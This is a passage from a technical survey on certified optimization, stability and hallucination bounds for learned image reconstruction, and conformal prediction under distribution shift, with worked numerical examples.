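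The table compares SE-Sync with the Gauss-Newton method, the standard local search in robotics, on three real datasets. Both programs ran in MATLAB on a laptop.

| Dataset | Poses | Measurements | Gauss-Newton (seconds) | SE-Sync (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | 1,661 | 6,275 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Cubicle | 5,750 | 16,869 | 136.9 | 13.1 |
| Rim | 10,195 | 29,743 | 575.4 | 36.7 |

Gauss-Newton reached the global optimum on all three datasets and on three synthetic ones, but the method doesn't prove that a solution is optimal. SE-Sync's loss agreed with its lower bound to at least ten digits, which shows that its solution was optimal to that precision.

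The relaxation assumes that measurement errors are equally large in every direction. Dümbgen and colleagues report that it needs redundant constraints when they aren't.

### Outliers

SE-Sync minimizes squared errors, so a single badly wrong measurement can ruin its answer. Such outliers are common. For example, software that matches points between two 3D scans may pair a corner of a table with a corner of a shelf.

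TEASER, an algorithm by Yang, Shi and Carlone, aligns two 3D scans even when some of the point matches between them are wrong. It solves for scale, rotation and translation separately. Distances between points within a scan don't depend on the scan's position or orientation, so comparing them across scans gives the scale. Subtracting one matched pair from another cancels the translation. The only difficult part left is the rotation, which TEASER solves for using a semidefinite relaxation.

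Yang and Carlone (2022), in *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, extended the approach to a broad class of problems. They use truncated least squares, in which a measurement with error r adds min(r²/β², 1) to the loss. Any error larger than β then counts the same, however large it is. This loss isn't a polynomial, but adding a sign θ for each measurement turns it into one:

min(a, 1) = the smaller value of (1 + θ)a/2 + (1 − θ)/2 over θ = +1 and θ = −1.

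A value of +1 keeps the measurement and −1 discards it. Deciding which measurements to keep is NP-hard in general.

The standard relaxation for polynomial problems has a row for every product of up to two variables, so it quickly becomes too large. With nine matrix entries for the rotation and 20 measurements, there are 29 variables and 465 such products, counting the constant 1. The relaxation then needs more than 67,000 linear conditions just to give equal products equal values, while the most reliable solvers can handle about 50,000. Yang and Carlone keep only the products that matter for this loss, which makes the relaxation about 100 times smaller, but off-the-shelf solvers could still handle only about 30 measurements.

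Their own solver, STRIDE, can handle problems with about 100 measurements. It alternates slow but reliable steps on the relaxed problem with jumps found by local search on the original problem. It can also start from the answer of a fast heuristic such as RANSAC, which fits many small random subsets of the data. STRIDE then either certifies that answer or finds a better one.

Yang and Carlone tested six problems, including estimating the pose of a satellite from a photograph. The relaxation stayed exact at outlier rates of up to 60% to 90%, depending on the problem. STRIDE was up to 100 times faster than existing solvers on medium-sized problems, but Yang and Carlone describe it as still far from real time.

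### Optimal but far from the truth

As in robust PCA, an answer can be provably optimal and still wrong. Suppose five thermometers hang in a room at 20 degrees, and each working one is accurate to within 0.5 degrees. The maximum consensus method picks the temperature that is within 0.5 degrees of as many readings as possible.

If three working thermometers read 19.8, 20.1 and 20.4 and two broken ones read 35, the optimal estimate agrees with the working ones and is off by at most 1 degree. If three of the five are broken and read 35, the optimal estimate is close to 35. A certificate would correctly prove that this estimate is optimal, even though it is off by about 15 degrees.

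Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, studies when an optimal answer must be close to the truth. He calls such conditions estimation contracts. Let n be the number of measurements and k the smallest number that determines the unknown, such as three points for a plane. The contract for maximum consensus requires at least (n + k)/2 correct measurements, or 52 out of 100 for a plane. The proof has two steps:

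1. The true answer agrees with all the correct measurements, so the optimal answer agrees with at least as many. Both groups contain more than half of the data and must share at least k measurements.
2. On any j of these shared measurements, both answers have errors of at most c, the noise limit. The predictions of the two answers therefore differ by at most 2c on each.

If the shared measurements constrain every direction well, answers with similar predictions must be close to each other. The error is then at most 2c√j/σ, where σ is the lowest value, over all groups of j selected measurements, of the smallest singular value of the equations that link the measurements to the unknown. Larger groups give better bounds, but there are more of them to search.

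The contract also requires that every set of k correct measurements determine the unknown. Carlone illustrates this with 15 points, nine on the true plane and six outliers on another plane. Nine is (15 + 3)/2, so there are enough correct points. But four of the nine lie on the line where the two planes cross. The wrong plane therefore passes through ten points, one more than the true plane, so maximum consensus picks it.

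Carlone proves a similar contract for truncated least squares that requires somewhat more correct measurements. Both contracts apply to the optimal answer, so using them first requires a certificate of optimality. He also proves contracts that hold even when the relaxation isn't exact, but most need much larger relaxations than people solve in practice.

None of these contracts for a single estimate covers Yang and Carlone's tests with 90% outliers. The optimum is often still close to the truth, because random errors are seldom consistent with each other. But real errors can be, as when a large moving object fills a camera's view. Most of the tracked points then lie on the object, and the best-supported estimate describes the camera's motion relative to it. For such cases Carlone adapts a method that returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth with high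 probability.

### Dual certificates for low-rank matrices

The convex approach to low-rank recovery picks the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that match the data. In *A convex lifting approach for the Calderón problem*, Alberti, Petit and Sanna (2025) review how a dual certificate proves that a given matrix X solves this problem. The certificate is a matrix H that is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices, has a largest singular value of at most 1, and makes ⟨X, H⟩ equal to the nuclear norm of X.

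The first property means that every matrix Y that matches the data satisfies ⟨Y, H⟩ = ⟨X, H⟩. By the second property, ⟨Y, H⟩ is at most the nuclear norm of Y. So no such Y has a smaller nuclear norm than X.

The 2 × 2 matrix with first row (2, 1) and second row (1, ?) has only one rank-1 completion, X, which puts 0.5 in the missing place and has nuclear norm 2.5. Here H must be zero at the missing entry, and the matrix with rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) works. Its singular values are 1 and 0.25, and ⟨X, H⟩ = 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Because the second singular value is strictly below 1, X is also the only solution. Alberti and colleagues call this the non-degenerate source condition.

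If a matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), filling in 4 gives the rank-1 completion, which has a nuclear norm of 5. Filling in 1 gives a nuclear norm of only 4, so minimizing the nuclear norm returns the wrong matrix, and no dual certificate exists for the rank-1 completion.

Alberti and colleagues apply this idea to the Calderón problem, which arises in a type of medical imaging. Electrodes on the skin apply voltages and measure currents, and the aim is to map the electrical conductivity inside the body. The usual iterative methods are guaranteed to work only if they start close to the right answer.

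In a standard reformulation, the unknown is a function q inside the body, and the electric potential u satisfies Δu = qu, where Δu is the sum of u's second derivatives. The product qu makes the problem non-convex. Alberti and colleagues introduce a new unknown F(x, y) = u(x)q(y), which is like a rank-1 matrix with infinitely many rows and columns. The equation becomes Δu(x) = F(x, x), which is linear in F. They then minimize the nuclear norm of F.

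If the non-degenerate source condition holds, this convex problem has the true q as its only solution. The condition has been proved, under some assumptions on q, for a toy model in which u is known everywhere inside the body. Whether it holds for measurements on the skin alone is an open question. Changes deep inside the body also barely affect the currents at the surface, and a convex formulation doesn't remove that difficulty.

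### General smooth functions

All these certificates rely on algebraic structure. *Non-Convex Optimization with Certificates and Fast Rates Through Kernel Sums of Squares* (Woodworth, Bach and Rudi, 2022) computes a lower bound on the minimum of a smooth periodic function f without such structure. For any number c and any nonnegative function g, f is never lower than c minus the largest value of |r|, where r = f − c − g. Finding that largest value can be as hard as the original problem, so the paper instead uses the sum of the absolute values of r's Fourier coefficients, which is never smaller.

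Take f(x) = cos 2πx + 0.1 cos 4πx, with c = −1 and g(x) = 1 + cos 2πx. The remainder is 0.1 cos 4πx, so f is never below −1.1. Since f(0.5) = −0.9, the minimum lies between −1.1 and −0.9. A more flexible g closes the gap:

f(x) + 0.9 = 0.2(1 + cos 2πx)(4 + cos 2πx).

The right side is never negative, so the minimum is exactly −0.9.

In general, g comes from a positive semidefinite matrix with n rows, one for each wave g may use. Finding the best c and g is a convex problem. For functions of d variables, the gap shrinks as n^(−m/d), where m grows with the number of derivatives the function has. If m = d, doubling n halves the gap but multiplies the theoretical computing time, which grows as n¹¹, by 2,048. The constants can also grow exponentially with d.

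In Woodworth and colleagues' one-dimensional test, the gap between the bounds was 0.24 with n = 25 and 0.01 with n = 100. In two dimensions, it was at most 10% of the function's range with n = 150 and below 1% with n = 750.

The method requires some limit on how quickly f can vary, such as a bound on its high-frequency waves.

### Constraints that must hold on new data

Sometimes whether a plan will work tomorrow matters more than whether it is optimal. A power company decides a day ahead which generators to run, using past days as examples of demand. The plan must meet the demand of every one of those days, but demand on a new day may exceed what the plan can supply. The scenario approach bounds the probability of this.

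The usual bound for non-convex problems applies only to the optimal plan, and calculating it may require solving the problem repeatedly, leaving out one past day each time. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) avoid both difficulties for constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(δ), where x is the plan and δ is the uncertain quantity, which affects only the right-hand side.

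In the power example, any plan that meets demand on every past day meets the highest past demand for each hour. A new day can therefore cause a shortfall only if demand sets a record in at least one hour. The chance of a new record doesn't depend on the plan, so the bound applies to every plan that satisfies the constraints, even a poor one from a solver that stopped early.

With a single constraint and N past observations, the probability that the risk of a violation exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)^N. For example, 270 observations guarantee a risk of at most 5%, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee is wrong. With q constraints, the bound becomes

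Σ C(N, m) ε^m (1 − ε)^(N−m), summed over m from 0 to q − 1,

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m observations out of N. A tighter bound is often available once the data are in. It depends on how many different days hold the hourly records, and one day of extreme demand may hold several.

Gallo and colleagues tested this on four simulated generators and real demand data from Spain. The schedule had 24 uncertain constraints, one for each hour, and 384 yes-or-no decisions. Their after-the-fact bound took 0.5 milliseconds to compute, while the standard one took 4 hours and 33 minutes. Their bound was slightly looser in some months and equal in the rest. They needed 533 days of data to guarantee in advance a risk of at most 10%, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. When they instead collected data in stages and stopped as soon as they had enough, they needed at most 376 days in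 100 trials.

The bound assumes that past and future days are independent draws from the same distribution. Gallo and colleagues therefore used only weekdays, and because demand changes with the seasons, they computed each bound from a three-month period. The guarantee for a schedule certified on summer data does not extend to winter.

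## Stability guarantees for learned reconstruction methods

The solvers in the last two sections compute each answer from the measurements and a general rule about what plausible answers look like. In imaging, trained networks are now often faster and more accurate. They have learned from earlier scans what images usually contain, so they can produce a sharp picture from fewer measurements, which shortens an MRI examination. But a detail in the picture may come from the earlier scans rather than from the patient.

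### How a network replaces the solver

A scanner turns an image x into measurements y = Ax + e, where A is a known matrix and e is noise. Total-variation minimization, a classical method, picks the image with the least total change in brightness between neighboring pixels among those that match y up to the noise level. Most of the work in a learned method happens before the scan, when its designers collect many known images with their measurements and adjust a network Ψ until Ψ(y) is close to x on average.

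*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) studies several network designs. The simplest applies a rough inverse of A and uses a network to clean up the result. Another also learns the inversion. A third alternates between a cleaning network and the step x ← x − λAᵀ(Ax − y), which moves the image toward agreement with the measurements.

Matching the measurements still leaves much of the image undetermined. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an MRI image with 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and a quarter as many measurements. The kernel of A, the set of patterns whose measurements are all zero, then has at least 49,152 dimensions. Adding any of these patterns to the image leaves the data unchanged, so the network has to infer the image's component in the kernel from its training.

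Suppose half the training images that match a given scan contain a small lesion. A network trained on squared error minimizes its expected error by drawing the lesion at half strength. A generative model, which produces realistic images, draws the lesion either fully or not at all, and its image looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong.

### Why accuracy costs stability

Take a scanner that records one pixel faithfully and a second pixel with a weight of only 0.01. The images (5, 0) and (5, 1) differ by 1, but their measurements, (5, 0) and (5, 0.01), differ by 0.01. If a method recovers both images to within η, its two outputs are at least 1 − 2η apart. It therefore stretches the difference between the measurements by a factor of at least

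(1 − 2η)/0.01,

which is 98 for η = 0.01. Noise of size 0.01 can then make the second pixel appear or disappear. Limiting the stretch to 10 avoids this, but the two outputs are then at most 0.1 apart. Their errors add up to at least 0.9, so at least one of the images comes out wrong by 0.45 or more. The argument applies to every method, trained or not.

A stable method can also hallucinate, that is, add realistic but false detail. Suppose Ψ has Lipschitz constant L and recovers an image with a certain detail to within δ, and the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if Ψ is then applied to measurements of the same image without the detail, and the noise is at most δ, its output is within (1 + 2L)δ of the image that contains the detail. For L = 2 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.05, while the detail may have size 1.

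They demonstrated this by training a network to reconstruct a brain image with two additions, a Mickey Mouse figure that the simulated scanner could not detect and a thumb that it could. When they gave the network a scan of the plain brain, the reconstruction included Mickey Mouse but not the thumb.

The limit does not apply if realistic images that look different always produce clearly different measurements. For sparse images, which consist of a few basic patterns, classical methods provably have an error of at most a constant times the noise, under conditions on A similar to the isometry condition for low-rank matrices. The limit also matters less when the noise is large, since an error of 1 is 100 times a noise level of 0.01 but only twice a noise level of 0.5. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that networks can be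 very robust relative to the noise when the noise is large.

### The dispute over instability

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks in three ways. They searched for tiny changes to the image or the measurements that changed the output most. They inserted small symbols and letters to see whether these appeared in the reconstructions. They also gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the reconstructions.

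| Network | Scan | Training images | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of samples | brains | tiny changes washed out an inserted heart symbol |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | brains | blurred the inserted symbols; worse with more samples |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | hearts | tiny changes caused believable false structures; symbols survived |
| MRI-VN | MRI with 15 coils, 15% | knees | tiny changes caused misleading artifacts; moderate loss of inserted detail |
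| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | medical images | tiny changes caused severe artifacts; worse with more samples |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | ellipses | lost every inserted detail; the sharpest decline with more samples |

The changes that ruined the networks' MRI images did not affect classical methods based on sparsity. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods, although they allowed that harmful changes might be rare in practice.

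Genzel and colleagues replied that this comparison was uneven, because Antun and colleagues had searched for the worst changes only against the networks. Genzel's group trained more than 25 networks and attacked total-variation minimization in the same way by differentiating through the steps of its solver. In every setting, including real MRI data, some standard network was at least as robust as the classical method. They also found that training on noiseless measurements can make a network unstable, and that adding random noise to those measurements is an effective remedy.

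Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks in the earlier test had been trained on data without noise. This can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP's training data did include noise. Their reply also relies on attacks rather than proofs. Total-variation minimization has been proved stable under suitable conditions, but the networks have not. Genzel and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that every learned method is stable.

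*The troublesome kernel* moved the focus from networks to the scanner. Its revised version, published in a journal in 2025, presents the limit as a property of any method that performs too well on images with nearly equal measurements. The paper reports an experiment with three copies of an iterative network, trained with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise. The copies trained with more noise were more stable, which agrees with Genzel and colleagues' advice about noise, but they were also less accurate.

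It is less clear how often such failures occur. Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise triggers them with nonzero probability, but it could be tiny. They get a high probability by centering the noise on a harmful change, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary scanner noise to be centered on one.

### Networks that exist but no algorithm can find

Even when a stable and accurate network exists, training may be unable to produce it. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, presents a 2022 theorem by Colbrook, Antun and Hansen about networks that solve standard sparse recovery problems. For every whole number K ≥ 3, there is a family of well-conditioned problems for which good networks exist, with these limits on computing them:

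- No algorithm can reliably produce a network accurate to K digits.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with an amount of data fixed in advance.

A computer can use only finitely many digits of the scanner's matrix, but the solution can jump when a later digit changes. For example, the minimizer of |x₁| + |x₂| subject to ax₁ + bx₂ = 1, with a and b near 1, is close to (1, 0) if a is slightly larger than b and close to (0, 1) if b is slightly larger.

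When a and b are exactly equal, an algorithm still has to stop and answer after reading finitely many digits. It would therefore give the same answer whether a later, unread digit made a larger or b larger. The correct solutions in those two cases are about 1.41 apart, so the answer is wrong by at least 0.7 in one of them.

Colbrook also reports a test with a 19 × 20 matrix and 8,000 training examples. On a problem designed to prevent errors below 0.1, two kinds of network had errors of 0.30 and 0.26. Supplying the inputs with a precision of 2⁻³⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰ made no difference.

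The theorem concerns specially constructed families, and a positive result accompanies it. If the matrix satisfies the robust null space property in levels, an algorithm can directly build networks called FIRENETs. A FIRENET with on the order of n layers is guaranteed a priori to have error at most of order δ + e⁻ⁿ, where δ combines the noise with the image's distance from a sparse image.

### Generative models as priors

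A different kind of guarantee replaces sparsity with a trained generator G, which turns a short code z of k numbers into an image. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, search for the code whose image best matches the data by minimizing ‖AG(z) − y‖. Let L be the generator's Lipschitz constant, and allow codes of length at most r. If A has suitably scaled random Gaussian entries and the number of measurements is at least a constant times k·log(Lr/δ), then with high probability

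‖G(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6·dist + 3‖e‖ + 2ε + 2δ.

Here dist is the distance from the true image to the nearest image the generator can make, δ is a chosen tolerance, and ε is how far the misfit reached by the search exceeds the smallest possible misfit.

A counting argument gives the number of measurements. About (Lr/δ)ᵏ sample codes are enough to get within δ of every image the generator can make. The chance that a random matrix badly distorts the distance between two given images falls exponentially with the number of measurements, so the number of measurements only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of sample codes, which is about k·log(Lr/δ). For k = 100 and Lr/δ = 10,000, this is about 921 before the constant factor, however many pixels the image has.

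The search over codes is non-convex, so gradient descent may not find the code with the smallest misfit. The theorem's error bound accounts for this through ε, the amount by which the misfit of the computed answer exceeds the smallest possible misfit. The smallest possible misfit is at least zero, so ε is at most the misfit of the computed answer, which is known once the search ends. A final misfit of 0.05 adds at most 0.1 to the error bound.

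The term dist is harder to control. If a generator has learned only healthy brains and a tumor puts the true image at distance 1 from the nearest image it can make, the reconstruction is wrong by at least 1, and the bound allows an error of 6. With Gaussian measurements, a large error usually leaves a visible misfit to the measured data. A real scanner's matrix is not Gaussian, and if the tumor lies near the matrix's kernel, the misfit may be negligible. Gottschling and colleagues point to examples in an influential paper on generative reconstruction, where the model put red lipstick on a man and drew eyes on top of sunglasses.

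### New scanners and new anatomy

The 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition to reconstruct brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual data, included a track with scans from another manufacturer's machines. According to the organizers' report, a page of which Colbrook reproduces, most scanners in the challenge stored extra samples along one direction of the scan, but the new manufacturer's files lacked them. This difference alone made many models useless until their designers modified them.

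Radiologists also found false blood vessels and a false groove in the brain's surface among the submissions. Three images with such errors scored 0.964, 0.938 and 0.938 on structural similarity, a standard measure on which 1 means identical. A high average similarity therefore does little to rule out a small false detail.

A change of anatomy can also reduce accuracy. Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) observed that a network trained on knees reconstructs brains poorly, although the same design trained on brains does well. Their remedy, test-time training, adjusts the network's weights separately for each new scan to make its output agree better with that scan's measurements. The method holds out some of the measurements and uses them to determine when to stop. For four natural shifts in MRI, it nearly closed the accuracy gap to a network trained on data from the new distribution. Guan (2025),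 in *Robust Machine Learning Methods in Solving Inverse Problems*, applies test-time adaptation to the related problem of an assumed matrix A that differs from the real one.

Test-time training needs no correct images, but its loss doesn't penalize false details in the part of the image in the kernel, because they don't change the predicted measurements. Training can improve that part only indirectly, by changing weights that also affect the visible part.

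### Adversarial training as regularization

For simple linear methods, one can prove what training achieves. A scanner's matrix splits an image into patterns and records the n-th pattern with a weight σ_n, its singular value. Dividing by σ_n recovers the pattern but magnifies the noise by 1/σ_n. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, study methods that multiply each measured pattern by a learned factor g_n. Training on squared error gives

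g_n = σ_nΠ_n/(σ_n²Π_n + Δ_n),

where Π_n is the pattern's mean squared strength in the training images and Δ_n is the mean squared noise. For the second pixel of the earlier scanner, with strength 1 and noise 0.01, the factor is 50. The method restores half of the pixel's brightness and magnifies the noise by 50 instead of 100.

Adversarial training instead minimizes the worst error that noise of size δ can cause, averaged over the training images. Burger and colleagues prove that this is a convergent regularization method, meaning it is stable at every noise level and its average worst-case error goes to zero as δ does. The error is measured only on the part of the image outside the kernel.

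In a variant that limits the noise on each pattern separately, a formula gives the best factors. For a pattern with σ = 0.01 whose strength is always +1 or −1, the method restores it fully when δ < 0.01 and removes it when δ > 0.01.

Burger and colleagues state that this variant also converges for any other distribution of images with finite average energy, which would be a guarantee under distribution shift. But their theorem holds only if every visible pattern occurs at least occasionally in the training images. The method assigns a factor of zero at every noise level to a pattern that never occurs in training, so it can't restore that pattern in a new image. With this condition, the proof works, but it covers only linear methods, and no work discussed here extends it to the deep networks in the dispute.

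### Diffusion models and bounds on hallucination

Learned reconstruction is already used in clinics. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) cites a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a learned method for faster MRI. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans for 95.7% of sequences, but new artifacts appeared in 84.8%. Some of these artifacts resembled signs of disease, although other images from the same examinations showed no lesions in those locations.

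Diffusion models reconstruct an image by alternating their usual denoising steps with steps that pull the image toward the measurements. They add a further difficulty because they can produce many different images for one scan. Researchers often treat the variation between these images as a measure of uncertainty, but this can fail if the model produces realistic images that lie outside the true distribution. Burger and colleagues describe the theoretical justification of many such methods as wide open.

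Iagaru and colleagues derive bounds that don't depend on how a method works. Let M be the set of realistic images, and assume the noise is bounded. The feasible set for measurements y contains every image in M that could have produced y. Let D be the diameter of the feasible set, the largest distance between two images in it.

If a method returns only images in M that match the data, then its output and the true image are both in the feasible set, so the error is at most D. The same bound holds for every image from a diffusion model that meets the two conditions. Two feasible images are D apart, so any single output is at least D/2 from one of them. For example, suppose M contains only the images (5, 0) and (5, 1), and noise below 0.01 produces the measurements (5, 0.005). Then D = 1, so the error is at most 1, but it is at least 0.5 for one of the two images.

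Iagaru and colleagues also prove that any method will hallucinate some small details if it is too stable, or if it matches the data and returns tightly clustered images. The details are small relative to D, which can be large enough to matter medically.

They estimate D from samples and prove that the estimate converges to the true value. With a finite sample, however, two feasible images give only a lower bound on D. An error of at least half the distance between them is unavoidable for one of the two, but ruling out larger hallucinations requires the whole set M. Most of their experiments use a finite collection of example images as M, so one can compare every pair, but the guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose anatomy is missing from the collection.

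### Mapping the alternatives and checking residuals

A user may want to see the other answers that fit the data, rather than a single number D. *Jackpot* (Munier, Soubies and Weiss, 2025) starts from one answer x* and looks for all nearby inputs whose predicted measurements differ from those of x* by at most ε. Its algorithm uses the derivatives of the measurement function to find the directions in which the measurements change least, then follows these directions along a curved surface. For example, if the only measurement is a point's distance from the origin, the surface bends around the circle of equally good answers, whereas a straight line would leave it.

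One test used the algorithm to examine how well the planets' positions over time determine their masses. It showed that Pluto's mass is very hard to determine this way. Astronomers once thought Pluto had twice the mass of Earth, but data from a space probe showed in 2015 that it has 1/455 of Earth's mass.

Munier and colleagues prove bounds on the distance between their surface and the true set near x*. They search only this neighborhood because finding every consistent input can be harder than finding all global minima of an almost arbitrary non-convex function. Their method can therefore miss a very different answer that fits equally well. The surface is also practical only if it has few dimensions, and the MRI kernel above has 49,152.

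Katende (2026), in *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty*, proposes an a posteriori certificate for problems governed by a physical equation. A heat source q, for example, determines the temperature u that sensors measure. For a computed pair (u, q), one can measure the mismatch with the sensor data, the violation of the equation and the violation of the boundary conditions. If these residuals are r₁, r₂ and r₃ and the noise is at most δ, then the error in q is at most

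C(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + δ)ᵖ.

The constants C and p come from a stability estimate, which has to be proved for a restricted set of plausible answers. With C = 2, p = 1/2 and a total of 0.01 inside the brackets, the error is at most 0.2. Halving this bound requires cutting the total to a quarter. For the two-pixel scanner, C is 100 and p is 1. If two different plausible answers give the same data and satisfy the same equations, no finite C exists.

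Katende's rule accepts a learned reconstruction if its bound exceeds that of a classical reconstruction by at most a small tolerance, and otherwise returns the classical one. In his tests, the rule accepted certified improvements and rejected hallucinated and half-trained candidates.

The name "no-harm" is too strong, because a smaller bound doesn't imply a smaller error. A learned answer with a bound of 0.2 may have an error of 0.19, while a classical one with a bound of 0.3 has an error of 0.05. The implemented rule also multiplies some residuals by adjustable weights. If a weight is below 1, the result can fall below the proven bound, in which case it is no longer a certificate.

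## Adapting to a changing distribution with guaranteed error rates

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, measures a model's errors on held-out examples and uses them to turn each prediction into a set of possible answers. The set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. The method needs no stability constant and no knowledge of how the model works. A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger.

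### Split conformal prediction

The most common version has four steps:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that measures how badly the label y fits the model's prediction for x. If the model predicts a number f(x), the score can be |y − f(x)|. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the scores of n labelled examples kept out of training, the calibration set.
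3. Let α be the allowed error rate. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
4. For a new input x, output every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Suppose a weather model's errors on nine held-out days were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.6 degrees. For α = 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q = 2.4. If the model predicts 18 degrees for tomorrow, the method outputs the range from 15.6 to 20.4 degrees.

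The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new day's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors. The range contains the true temperature exactly when that rank is at most 8, which happens with probability 80%. In general, the coverage is at least k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

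This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet and a 90% target, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* measured an average coverage of 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave a threshold that reached 90%. A slightly higher threshold raised that share to 90.4% and increased the average prediction set from 1.8 to 2.0 labels. With few examples, one can use the largest calibration score as the threshold. The chance that all 29 scores in a calibration set are too low for 90% coverage is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The scenario approach uses the same formula.

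Conformal prediction can also be used to decide when to stop an optimization solver. An exact solver often finds the best solution long before it can prove that nothing better exists. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, Clarke and Stellato (2026) describe a run in which the solver found the optimum after 57 seconds and took almost 120 to prove it. They train a network to estimate how far the current solution is from optimal, and use conformal prediction to set the threshold at which the solver stops. This cut solving time by more than 60%, with a 95% probability that the solution is within 0.1% of optimal. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution as the calibration problems.

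If the distribution shifts, the rank argument fails. If all the weather model's errors double, only those that would have been within 1.2 degrees stay within 2.4, and coverage falls from 80% to about 50%. The effect on coverage depends on how the shift changes the scores. The ImageNet paper also tested a simple method that predicts where a car will be in six seconds. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors, but calibrating on cars driving straight and testing on turning cars reduced coverage from 90% to 66.9%.

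### Reweighting for a known covariate shift

Under covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore coverage by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability density of x in the new distribution divided by its density in the old one. For a new input x, calibration score i gets the weight

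pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)].

The remaining weight goes to a placeholder score of infinity for the new example, whose score is unknown. The threshold q is the smallest value at which the scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

This works because of how likely each of the n + 1 examples is to be the new one, if we don't know which one is. They are all equally likely without a shift, but under a shift the probability is proportional to w.

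In the weather example, suppose the two largest errors occurred on stormy days, and storms become three times as common relative to calm days. Stormy days get weight 3 and calm days weight 1, since a constant factor in w cancels out. For a calm new day, the total weight is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, and 80% of it is 11.2. The scores up to 2.4 have a total weight of only 10, so the threshold rises to 3.6. If storms become five times as common and the new day is stormy, the calibration scores have a total weight of 17 out of 22, which is less than 80%. The threshold is therefore infinite and the set contains every temperature, because two stormy days are too little evidence for a finite range.

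The proof requires that the ratio w be known exactly, up to a constant factor, and that every input possible under the new distribution was also possible under the old one. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. An artificial shift lowered coverage from 90.2% to 82.2%, and reweighting with the true ratio raised it to 90.8%.

In practice, users have to estimate the ratio, which they can do from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives x a probability p of being new, w(x) is proportional to p/(1 − p). Two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage on the airfoil data. One of them sometimes returned p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped p at 0.99. Estimating the ratio is much harder for images than for the airfoil data, which have only five input features,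 and the theorem doesn't cover errors in the estimate.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same weighting to label shift, using the ratio of new to old label frequencies.

### Enlarging the threshold for a bounded shift

If the new distribution is unknown but not too far from the old one, a higher threshold can cover every distribution it might be. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures distance with f-divergences, which depend on ratios of probabilities. One example is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (q − p)²/p over all outcomes, where p is an outcome's old probability and q is its new one.

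As in the Hellinger bound of Weber and colleagues, only two outcomes matter, "covered" and "missed". If a threshold covers a share β of the old distribution and the divergence is at most ρ, it still covers at least

β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

of the new one. For ρ = 0.1, a threshold that covers 96.1% of the old data guarantees 90% after the shift. This allows two equally common groups to change to 66% and 34%, for example. The threshold is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores, so the method needs no data from the new distribution, but someone has to choose ρ.

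Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking for groups of inputs in the existing data where coverage is worst, and raising the threshold until it covers them too. Finding the worst group among many input features is usually a non-convex problem, so they search along random directions, or along one direction in which a simple regression finds that the scores rise. They call this a heuristic because the next shift may be larger than any in the existing data.

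The ImageNet paper, from August 2026, compares two ways of enlarging the threshold. It allows a shift to move every score by at most η, a strict form of Wasserstein distance, and in some versions also to change a share ρ of the scores arbitrarily. For an error rate α, K calibration examples and a probability b that the calibration set is misleading, the conformal threshold is

[quantile of the scores at level 1 − α + √(ln(1/b)/(2K)) + ρ] + η.

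With α = b = 10%, K = 1,000 and ρ = 0.02, the level is 95.4%. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization (DRO) handles sampling error by adding a radius to the threshold instead of raising the level.

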